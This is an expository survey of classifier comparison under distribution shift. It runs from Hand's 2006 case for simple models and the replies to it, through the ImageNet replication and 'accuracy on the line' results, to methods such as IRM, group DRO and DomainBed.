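Hand's argument starts from the order in which models improve. A simple model captures the largest patterns in the data, so a more complex one can add only what is left. He illustrates this with a regression in which every input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and a correlation of $\rho$ with every other input. The share of the outcome's variance that $d$ inputs leave unexplained is then (simplified from his formula)

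$$V(d) = 1 - \frac{0.25\,d}{1+(d-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho = 0$, each input explains another 25% of the variance, and four inputs explain all of it. If $\rho = 0.5$, the first input explains 25%, the second adds 8.3% and the third adds 4.2%. Each of these three inputs would explain 25% on its own, but most of what the second and third explain overlaps with the first.

He then drew a random sample of ten standard datasets. For each, he compared the lowest error rate he could find in the literature with that of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method from 1936 that separates classes with straight boundaries. The last column below shows LDA's improvement over always guessing the most common class, as a share of the best method's improvement.

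| Dataset | Commonest class | LDA | Best method | Share achieved by LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% |
| Vehicles | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% |

The share was at least 85%, to the nearest per cent, on all ten datasets.

### Borrowers who change over time

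Hand next argues that training data rarely come from the same distribution as the data people later use the classifier on. His main example uses 92,258 unsecured loans that a large British bank made between 1993 and 1997. He trained LDA and a decision tree on every second customer among the first 5,000, then tested both on the other half of those 5,000 and on later customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by around the 40,000th customer.

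These were 24-month loans, so the bank would have had to wait two years after the 5,000th loan to know how all of the first 5,000 turned out. It would have been dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer when it first used the tree, and the tree's lead would already have been fading.

Hand's explanation is that complex classifiers model small details of the training distribution, which are less likely to last than large ones. This explanation works only if drift adds more errors to the complex classifier than to the simple one. If drift added the same number to both, the tree would keep its whole lead.

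### Uncertain definitions, labels and costs

The problem itself can also change. Lenders commonly count a customer as having defaulted after three months of missed payments, but in a different economy they might find four months more useful. A classifier tuned closely to the old definition could then be slightly wrong under the new one.

Wrong labels can cause trouble even when they are random. Suppose a bank loses nine times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one, so it should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. If 5% of the customers in each class have the wrong label (invented figures), someone with a true risk of $p$ appears to have a risk of

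$$0.95p + 0.05(1-p) = 0.05 + 0.9p.$$

A true risk of 5.6% then looks like 10%, and the bank refuses many people it should accept. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the threshold is 50%, and a true risk of 50% still looks like 50%. Hand points out that most comparisons assume equal costs, although he suspects costs are rarely equal in practice.

He also distrusted comparisons between methods, because people who invent a method know how to get the best results from it, and some methods will do well by chance when everyone tests on the same few datasets. He concluded that small reported gains may not exist in practice, though he did not claim that all progress was illusory. He also concluded that people who don't know how their problem will change should prefer simple models.

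### Friedman's and Holte's objections

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted most of Hand's premises but not the conclusion. He compared the methods in the table of ten datasets by their remaining errors. On six of the datasets, LDA made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on image segmentation it made nearly six times as many. He wrote that if a program that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail.

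Hand (2006) accepted in his *Rejoinder* that the ratio of errors might be the right measure for postal codes, because he imagined that the distribution of handwritten digits is fairly static. Where distributions change quickly, he would put little trust in even a tenfold reduction from 0.1% errors to 0.01%, because a slight shift could change the error rate by more than that difference.

This reply is only partly convincing. Suppose a shift adds 0.5 percentage points of errors to both classifiers. Their error rates rise from 0.1% and 0.01% to 0.6% and 0.51%, so the ratio falls from 10 to about 1.2, but the better classifier still misclassifies nine fewer letters in every 10,000. That advantage disappears only if the shift adds more errors to the better classifier than to the other.

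Friedman doubted that drift would harm complex classifiers more than simple ones. Most modern methods have a regularisation setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, and a user who expects drift can increase it. Older methods are restricted by their design, and the amount of restriction isn't chosen to suit the problem. Hand agreed, but replied that if nobody knows how much regularisation a problem needs, there is no reason to expect the modern method to do better than the old one.

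In *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* (2006), Robert Holte objected to the point about costs and described cost curves, which show a classifier's expected cost for every combination of misclassification costs and class frequencies. Each combination is reduced to a single number between 0 and 1, and a classifier's expected cost plotted against that number is a straight line. On Japanese credit data, C4.5's decision tree had a lower expected cost than a one-question tree when the number was below about 0.45, and a higher one when it was above. A bank that knows whether its number is above or below 0.45 can therefore choose the better tree without knowing its exact costs. But Holte conceded that researchers had no such method for shifts within a class.

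His own results on diminishing returns were mixed. He compared trees with zero, one and two levels of questions on 15 datasets, and on four of them the second level added more accuracy than the first.

Stine, another commentator, was disappointed that Hand had not given more examples in which complex models failed. Hand answered that, for any single example, someone could reply that a still more elaborate model could have allowed for the drift. That is true, but his claim about the gap between classifiers still rests mostly on one chart from one bank. Practice offered some support. Hand reports that Gayler, who wrote from the perspective of credit scoring, said the industry regularly tests new methods but rarely adopts them, even though small gains in accuracy are worth a lot of money to it.

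Friedman and Hand did agree that getting representative training data is generally more important than the choice of classifier.

### A second test set for ImageNet

Thirteen years later, a much larger comparison became available. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers had for years measured progress in image recognition on its test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the original source, and showed each to at least ten paid online workers, who marked whether it belonged to its class. They then chose ten images per class so that the workers' approval rates matched those of the original images. They also made a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10,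 a smaller collection with ten classes.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the models. Fisher vectors and random features are the best methods from before convolutional neural networks, which make up most of the rest of the list.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
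| ImageNet: NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

The ranking hardly changed, and the gaps between models grew. On ImageNet, PNASNet's lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. On CIFAR-10, the best network's lead over random features grew from 12.8 points to 22.4. In a straight-line fit to all the models, a one-point lead on the original test set corresponded to a lead on the new one of 1.11 points for ImageNet and 1.69 for CIFAR-10. This is the opposite of what Hand's argument implies. It is also evidence against the worry that years of tuning on the original test images had inflated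 the latest models' scores, because those models lost the least accuracy.

It is less clear whether small leads survive. PNASNet was 0.4 points ahead of NASNet on the original test set and level with it on the new one. The new set has 10,000 images, so each accuracy is uncertain by about 0.9 points, which is too much to tell whether the lead disappeared. A high correlation across models with accuracies from 21% to 83% is compatible with many changes in rank among models with similar accuracy.

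Recht and colleagues also varied how they picked images from the same Flickr pool. When they took the ten images approved most often in each class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set, instead of 11.8 points lower. This difference of about 14 points is roughly the whole range among the convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. Still, plotting the models' new accuracy against their original accuracy gave a similar line for each choice of images.

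### Why the new images were harder

The matching step was less successful than it looked. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses coins to explain why. Suppose the coins in one pile always land heads and the coins in another are fair. If we flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair ones that land heads every time, the two groups have identical records, but the fair coins are still fair. Similarly, the average Flickr photograph is less clear than the average ImageNet one, so a high approval rate from ten workers is more likely to be due to luck if the photograph came from Flickr.

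Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image and found average approval rates of 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the new test set. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

The new ImageNet test set represents a mild shift. It has the same classes, source and period as the original, but its pictures are somewhat less clear. A better classifier should remain better on such pictures, so this result alone is weak evidence that its advantage would carry over to data from hospitals or banks.

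### A linear relation between accuracies

Later studies covered more models and more kinds of shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 models on five datasets. Both studies plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy, on scales stretched near 0% and 100%. The first study used the logit, $\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and the second used the probit, the inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ of the normal distribution function. The two give similar results.

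On these scales the models often lay very close to a straight line. The line explained at least 99% of the variation for CIFAR-10 models on four other collections of similar images, and 98% for satellite images from later years, with accuracy measured on the worst-performing region. For photographs of wild animals from new camera sites, it explained 88% among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

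The Ben-David bound gives no reason to expect this result. It only limits how far apart the two accuracies can be, but here they differed a lot and one still predicted the other precisely.

Miller and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and random forests as well as deep networks. On shifts such as the one between CIFAR-10 and its replicas, all of them followed the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy in the new domain. Hand was concerned with how simple models compare with complex ones, and here the complex models lost no more than their original accuracy predicted. Training on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the images, also moved models along the line. So for these shifts, a better algorithm and more data from the same source are interchangeable, because the benefit of either in the new domain depends only on how much it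 adds to in-distribution accuracy.

### Effective robustness

As an invented example, suppose the line for some new domain is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{out}) = 0.9\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{in}) - 0.8.$$

| Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy out of distribution |
|---|---|
| 76% | 55.9% |
| 86% | 69.7% |
| 98% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 96.6% |

Accuracy falls for both the 76% and the 86% model, but the better one's lead grows from 10 points to almost 14. Its advantage shrinks when measured by the ratio of errors. The weaker model made 1.7 times as many errors as the stronger one before the shift and makes about 1.5 times as many after it. Hand and Friedman could therefore disagree about whether the advantage had grown, but any line with a positive slope preserves the ranking.

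Now suppose a third model has 76% accuracy in distribution and 66% out of distribution. The line predicts 55.9%, so this model is about 10 points better than expected. Taori and colleagues call this excess effective robustness. If $\beta(x)$ is the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line predicts for an in-distribution accuracy of $x$, a model $f$ has effective robustness

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)).$$

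The third model is still worse in the new domain than the 86% model, which has no effective robustness, so the 86% model is the better choice of the two for that domain.

For this reason, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, how much a change to a model raises its accuracy under the shift. Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. For example, networks trained to resist tiny deliberate changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test that takes a network's worst result among neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than an ordinary ResNet-50. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they were also less accurate under the shift.

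Few of the models Taori and colleagues tested had much effective robustness to natural shifts. Most of the exceptions were trained on much larger and more varied datasets, as was CLIP, a later model that learned from captioned images.

### Why there would be a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model. Give every image a difficulty $\tau$ and every classifier a skill $s$, and let the classifier be right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy on the whole test set is

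$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

On the probit scale, accuracy is a linear function of skill. A second test set with a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$ gives a different linear function of the same skill, so the accuracies on the two sets are linearly related on that scale. The model assumes that the same images are hard for all classifiers, so it fails if a shift introduces images that are hard for one classifier and easy for another.

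Miller and colleagues derive a line from a different model, which shows more about when to expect one. Two classes have inputs scattered around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$ in every direction. In the new domain the centre $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, averaging over the two classes' symmetric positions,

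$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term gives the same line for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the second term is tiny. If $\beta = \gamma\sigma$, the paper's bound implies that, with 95% probability, the second term moves accuracy by at most about one point in 10,000 dimensions and up to 11 points in 100 dimensions.

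So the line depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If the shift changes a feature that only some classifiers use, the second term is large for those classifiers and zero for the rest.

### Spurious features can reverse the ranking

In an invented example, a core feature gives the right label in 85% of cases in every domain. A spurious feature gives the right label in 95% of training cases, but less often elsewhere. Predictor $B$ always follows the core feature. Predictor $A$ follows the spurious feature on a random half of cases and the core feature on the rest.

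| How often the spurious feature is right | Accuracy of $A$ | Accuracy of $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training domain) | 90% | 85% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 85% |
| 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 80% | 82.5% | 85% |
| 10% | 47.5% | 85% |

A mild shift halves $A$'s advantage, a slightly stronger one removes it, and an even stronger one reverses it. If we plotted predictors that use the spurious feature to different degrees, the points would lie on a rising line for the second row and on a falling line for each of the last two rows.

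Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove a similar result for linear regression. If the spurious features change enough between domains, adding one more of them lowers the error in the training domain and raises it in the new one. They also looked for real datasets on which accuracy in the new domain falls as accuracy in the training domain rises. One of their datasets was Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumour tissue on slides from a hospital not in the training data. Miller and colleagues had already found no linear relationship between the two accuracies on this dataset. Models with 95% accuracy in distribution ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital.

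Teney and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes over the data. Within nearly every network, more passes slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. This inverse relationship disappeared when they plotted only the ten-pass models from all ten networks together. They think earlier studies missed such patterns because those studies sampled models in this way.

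Teney and colleagues found inverse relations to some extent on four of five other datasets. One was a set of bird photographs in which the background, land or water, is a spurious clue to the species. These results show that the ranking can reverse on real data, but Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often this happens. Much of their evidence compares versions of one algorithm at different stages of training, which is weaker evidence about two different, fully trained algorithms.

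Their warning about model selection applies more widely. In many studies, researchers keep only the version of each algorithm with the highest in-distribution accuracy, so they can't discover an algorithm that trades some of that accuracy for more accuracy on other distributions.

### An advantage that ends at the next level of noise

Handwritten digits were Friedman's example of a problem where better classifiers are useful, and Hand had granted that their distribution hardly changes. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) shifted it by adding ten levels of random noise to digit images. They trained models on clean images and images with the lowest level of noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 algorithms designed for distribution shift. For each algorithm, they picked the three of 20 models that did best at noise level 4 and tested them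 at higher levels.

| Algorithm and network | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD, small network | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup, small network | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Spectral decoupling, ResNet-50 | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

CAD scored about a point higher than Mixup at level 4 but more than 10 points lower at level 6. Ordinary training and spectral decoupling were almost tied at level 4 and about 22 points apart at level 6, although the three models with ordinary training varied a lot by then. Choosing the best models at level 4 inflates the level 4 scores, so part of each fall is due to the selection.

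A component's advantage also depended on which other components it was used with. At level 4, Mixup was 15 points better than ordinary training with the small network but 12 points worse with ResNet-50.

Miller and colleagues also found that the line fit poorly when they added independent noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images, explaining only 44% of the variation between models. It explained 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. This fits their theory, in which a line appears if the shift changes the spread of the data by the same factor in every direction.

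### Changed labels and wrong labels

Concept shift breaks the linear relation between accuracy in the old domain and accuracy in the new one when it affects the cases that give a predictor its advantage. Suppose there are two labels, and the right label flips for 10% of cases. If each of two predictors is as accurate on those cases as on the rest, a 10-point lead shrinks to 8 points and the ranking stays the same. But if one predictor's whole lead comes from the cases that flip, it ends up behind by exactly as much as it was ahead.

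Label errors in the training domain can have the same effect. Suppose a hospital's text-reading program regularly mislabels X-rays from its portable scanner. A flexible algorithm may learn this pattern and score well on the hospital's test set, which contains the same errors. A simple algorithm that can't represent the pattern would score worse there, but could do better at a hospital with correct labels.

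Purely random errors in the test labels are less harmful. If 5% of the labels are wrong, every lead shrinks by a tenth, but the algorithms' ranking stays the same. Random errors in the training labels can do more damage, because a flexible algorithm may memorise them, and the new domain may have more inputs that resemble the mislabelled examples. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) is about noisy data.

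### Whether the benchmarks test the right thing

If models on a benchmark lie on a rising line, the features that help in the training domain also help in the new one, at least for those models. Such a benchmark can't show whether an algorithm would avoid a spurious feature that becomes misleading. The lines may therefore partly reflect which shifts researchers chose to include. Teney and colleagues cite Mania and Sra's explanation that many benchmarks contain only mild shifts.

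A small change in the choice of domains can greatly alter the result. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports tests on coloured digits, where colour is a spurious clue to the label. Colour was related to the label in the same direction in two domains and in the opposite direction in a third. Standard algorithms were accurate in the first two but did poorly in the third. Adding another domain with the usual direction left a large gap between the worst domain and the typical one, while adding one with the reversed direction nearly closed it. An average over domains that mostly share one direction would hide the poor accuracy in a reversed domain.

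### What remains of Hand's argument

The premise that simple classifiers capture most of the attainable accuracy does not hold for ImageNet. The table shows Hand's own measure, calculated from the accuracies that Recht and colleagues report, with older methods in place of LDA. The measure is the older method's improvement over always guessing one class, as a share of the best model's improvement.

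| Older method | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features | 86% | 74% |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors | 42% | 33% |

The 86% on CIFAR-10 is within the range Hand found in 2006. The share is lower on the new test set for both datasets, so the older methods became less competitive after the shift. The ImageNet figures may be too low, because Recht and colleagues' version of Fisher vectors scored well below that method's published results.

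The premise that training and deployment distributions differ has strong support, since even a careful attempt to copy a test set produced a different distribution. The premise that details of the problem are arbitrary also has strong support, since changing the rule for choosing images moved accuracy by about as much as several years of improvements in algorithms did.

Hand's doubts about published comparisons have also held up. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented standard training performed as well as algorithms designed for new domains. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) says this result showed that most of the earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

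An algorithm can keep its advantage in a new domain even when performance varies far more between domains than between algorithms, because a shift often lowers every algorithm's performance together. The advantage is lost when it comes from something that does not carry over, such as a spurious feature or a labelling habit. It may also be lost when the lead is less than a percentage point, which is too small to establish reliably even with 10,000 test images.

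The evidence for the line comes mainly from image classifiers built up to 2021, whereas Hand had in mind tabular data about people. Concept shift caused most of the large accuracy drops that Liu and colleagues found in such data, so a bank has less reason than a photo service to assume that its best algorithm will stay the best. Testing a few existing models on 400 labelled cases from the new domain would measure each model's accuracy with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, enough to notice if a 10-point lead has reversed.

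## Algorithms designed for distribution shift

Most of the algorithms compared so far pool all the training examples and minimise their average loss, which makes sense if deployment resembles training. Papers in this field call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Researchers have designed other algorithms for cases where deployment differs from training. Each assumes that the shift leaves something unchanged, and most need information that ERM ignores, such as unlabelled deployment inputs or a record of each example's domain.

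### Importance weighting

If some kinds of case are more common in deployment than in training, one can make each training example of those kinds count for more. Importance weighting minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i), \qquad w(x,y)=\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}.$$

The weights replace $p$ with $q$, so the expected value of this average is the risk in deployment. Under covariate shift, the weight is $q(x)/p(x)$, which one can estimate from unlabelled inputs. Under label shift, it is $q(y)/p(y)$, which requires only the new base rates.

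Suppose 900 of 1,000 training examples are of a common type and 100 of a rare type, and deployment is split 50/50 (invented figures). The weights are $0.5/0.9 = 0.556$ and $0.5/0.1 = 5$. Unequal weights make an average noisier, and the effective sample size measures by how much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{900 \times 0.556^2 + 100 \times 5^2} = 360.$$

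If the loss varies equally within both types, the weighted average is as precise as a plain average over 360 examples from deployment. The table compares this with three ways to collect 800 more examples.

| Training set | Weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 900 common, 100 rare | 0.556 and 5 | 360 |
| 800 more common examples | 0.529 and 9 | 378 |
| 800 more from the same source (720 common, 80 rare) | 0.556 and 5 | 648 |
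| 800 more rare examples | 1 and 1 | 1,800 |

The rare examples are worth far more than the common ones. No number of common examples could raise the effective size above 400, because half of the average would still come from the same 100 rare examples.

With no rare examples at all, weighting does nothing, because the sum then contains only common cases whatever the weights.

Weighting can also fail when the training data includes the rare examples. A large neural network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so the loss on each is close to zero, and multiplying it by five changes little. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting had little effect on neural networks without regularisation.

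### Aligning features across domains

Ganin and colleagues published domain-adversarial training in 2016, and Cai and colleagues tried it on the satellite images. The method trains three networks together. The first turns inputs into features, the second predicts the label from the features, and the third predicts the domain from them. The updates to the first network make the label easier to predict and the domain harder to predict. The method needs inputs from at least two domains, and these can include unlabelled deployment inputs. CORAL is simpler and matches only the means and covariances of the features across domains.

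Matching the distribution of features across domains assumes that the matched features can still predict the label. Suppose 1% of patients are sick at one hospital and 30% at another, but the features have exactly the same distribution at both. Any predictor based on these features flags the same share $s$ of patients as sick at both hospitals. Its error rate is at least $|s - 1\%|$ at the first and $|s - 30\%|$ at the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 29 percentage points, even if the illness is easy to detect. Matching the features separately within each label avoids this problem but requires labels from every domain.

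### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) looks for an unchanging relation between features and label rather than an unchanging distribution of features. Its example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. In one country, 80% of the photographed cows might stand on green pasture, and in another, 90%. The difference is evidence that the link between cows and grass is unreliable, but pooling and shuffling the photographs discards it.

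Let $e$ stand for a training domain, $\Phi$ for the function that computes the features, and $w$ for the final classifier. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint means that the same final classifier must be the best one in every training domain. This is hard to compute, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

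$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Bigl[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\bigl\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \bigr\rVert^2 \Bigr].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and $w$ is a number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output up or down would lower the loss in some domain, the gradient in that domain isn't zero, so the penalty is positive.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with an outcome $y$, a cause $x_1$ and an effect $x_2$:

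$$x_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad y = x_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad x_2 = y + N(0,1).$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. A regression on both inputs gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on $x_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both domains, so IRM should keep $x_1$ and drop $x_2$.

IRM needs several labelled domains, and the spurious relation must differ between them. IRMv1, the practical version, can also miss the invariant relation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that IRMv1 failed on images of coloured digits, most visibly when the reliable feature was colour rather than the digit.

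### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\,[\ell(\theta;(x,y))].$$

$\hat{P}_g$ is the training data from group $g$, and $\theta$ is the predictor's parameters. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups whose current loss is high. It requires a group label for every training example and assumes that the deployment data is a mixture of the same groups.

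Sagawa and colleagues defined each group by a label and a feature that might be spurious. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting bird photographs onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training examples show waterbirds on land. They also used CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious clue to contradiction.

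At first, group DRO gave little or no improvement on CelebA and MultiNLI, because the networks already fitted nearly every training example in every group. It became useful once the researchers ended training early or strongly penalised large weights. After tuning, group DRO classified 91.4% of the worst group in Waterbirds correctly, against 63.7% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy on test data from the training distribution was lower, 93.5% against 97.0%.

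The choice of groups strongly affects whether minimising the worst-group loss stops a model from relying on a spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under technical conditions, minimising the loss in the worst training domain is equivalent to minimising some weighted average of the losses across the training domains. If the spurious feature helps in all of them, no such weighting stops the model from using it. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem because their groups included cases where the spurious feature pointed to the wrong label.

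### Adapting at test time

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled deployment inputs to change the predictor. Many image networks standardise their internal features with means and standard deviations stored during training. BN-Adapt, a method by Schneider and colleagues, recalculates these statistics from deployment inputs, so it needs neither deployment labels nor a second training domain.

This works if the shift only moves or stretches the features. In an invented example, half of the training patients are sick, a feature averages +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the classifier flags values above zero. If a new scanner adds 3 to every value, subtracting the new mean restores the classifier's original accuracy. If the scanner stays the same but 90% of patients at a new clinic are sick, the mean rises to 0.8 only because the mix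 of patients has changed. Subtracting it as if the scanner had changed lowers the average for sick patients to 0.2. The classifier then misses 42% of sick patients instead of 16%, and its overall error rate rises from 16% to 38%.

### DomainBed

By 2020, dozens of papers had reported algorithms that generalised to new domains better than ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that differences in networks, datasets and tuning made these reports hard to compare, so they built a common test called DomainBed. They used it to compare ordinary training with eight specialised algorithms, including IRM, group DRO, CORAL and domain-adversarial training, on seven image datasets. Each dataset was divided into domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the one held out. They tried 20 random choices of settings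 for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

Many earlier papers didn't report how they chose an algorithm's settings. DomainBed's main rule is to hold back a fifth of each training domain and keep the settings with the highest accuracy on those examples. The next table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains under this rule.

| Algorithm | All seven collections | DomainNet | Terra Incognita |
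|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 41.2% | 47.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 41.8% | 46.4% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 38.4% | 48.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any of the three selection rules they tried. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, by between 0.8 and 2 points. They attribute this to a larger network, random alterations of the training images and careful tuning. They add that the same techniques might also improve some rival algorithms, so the result does not refute the earlier papers.

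Published gains have continued to shrink when other researchers repeat the experiments. IB-ERM, a 2021 algorithm, had a published accuracy of 56.4% on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different camera sites. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 50.3% for IB-ERM in a new run, against 49.0% for ordinary training. Different rules for choosing settings could explain much of such a drop. In DomainBed, using the hidden domain to choose settings raised the accuracy of ordinary training on these photographs from 47.2% to 52.7%.

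### Nineteen methods and three shifts

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reached the more favourable conclusion that researchers had made progress over ordinary training. They trained over 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets under three kinds of shift: a spurious feature, a rare type of case that becomes common, and a type missing from training.

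The two studies disagree less than it seems. Wiles and colleagues found the largest and most consistent gains from pretraining and from altering the training images, both of which DomainBed's ordinary training already included on its natural images. They found only limited gains from algorithms built for new domains, such as IRM and domain-adversarial training, and from adaptive methods such as BN-Adapt.

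No method was best throughout. The most consistent method for spurious features was a generative network that redraws each training image with a different value of that feature. For rare types, it was pretraining. Domain-adversarial training and training on altered images did best on tumour slides from new hospitals. Random colour changes were essential on two artificial datasets but harmful on the tumour slides. This makes sense, because altering a feature helps only if the feature carries no information about the label. Wiles and colleagues concluded that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone.

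### Balancing the data instead

Researchers could also use the group labels that group DRO needs to change the training set. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, cut every group down to the size of the smallest, then used ordinary training. On CelebA, this leaves 5,548 of 162,770 examples, or 3.4% (calculated from their counts). The next table compares their worst-group accuracies with those of Sagawa and colleagues.

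| Dataset | Ordinary, Sagawa | Group DRO, Sagawa | Ordinary, Idrissi | Balanced groups, Idrissi | Group DRO, Idrissi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

Group DRO's advantage over ordinary training fell from 27.7 points in the first study to 1.6 in the second on Waterbirds, and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA. Group DRO itself did slightly worse in the second study, but most of the change came from ordinary training doing much better. The most likely reason is tuning, since Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, including the learning rate and batch size.

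Balancing averaged 78.8% and group DRO 80.5% over these datasets and a fourth, of online comments. Each pass over the data took 5 minutes with balancing and 39 minutes with group DRO.

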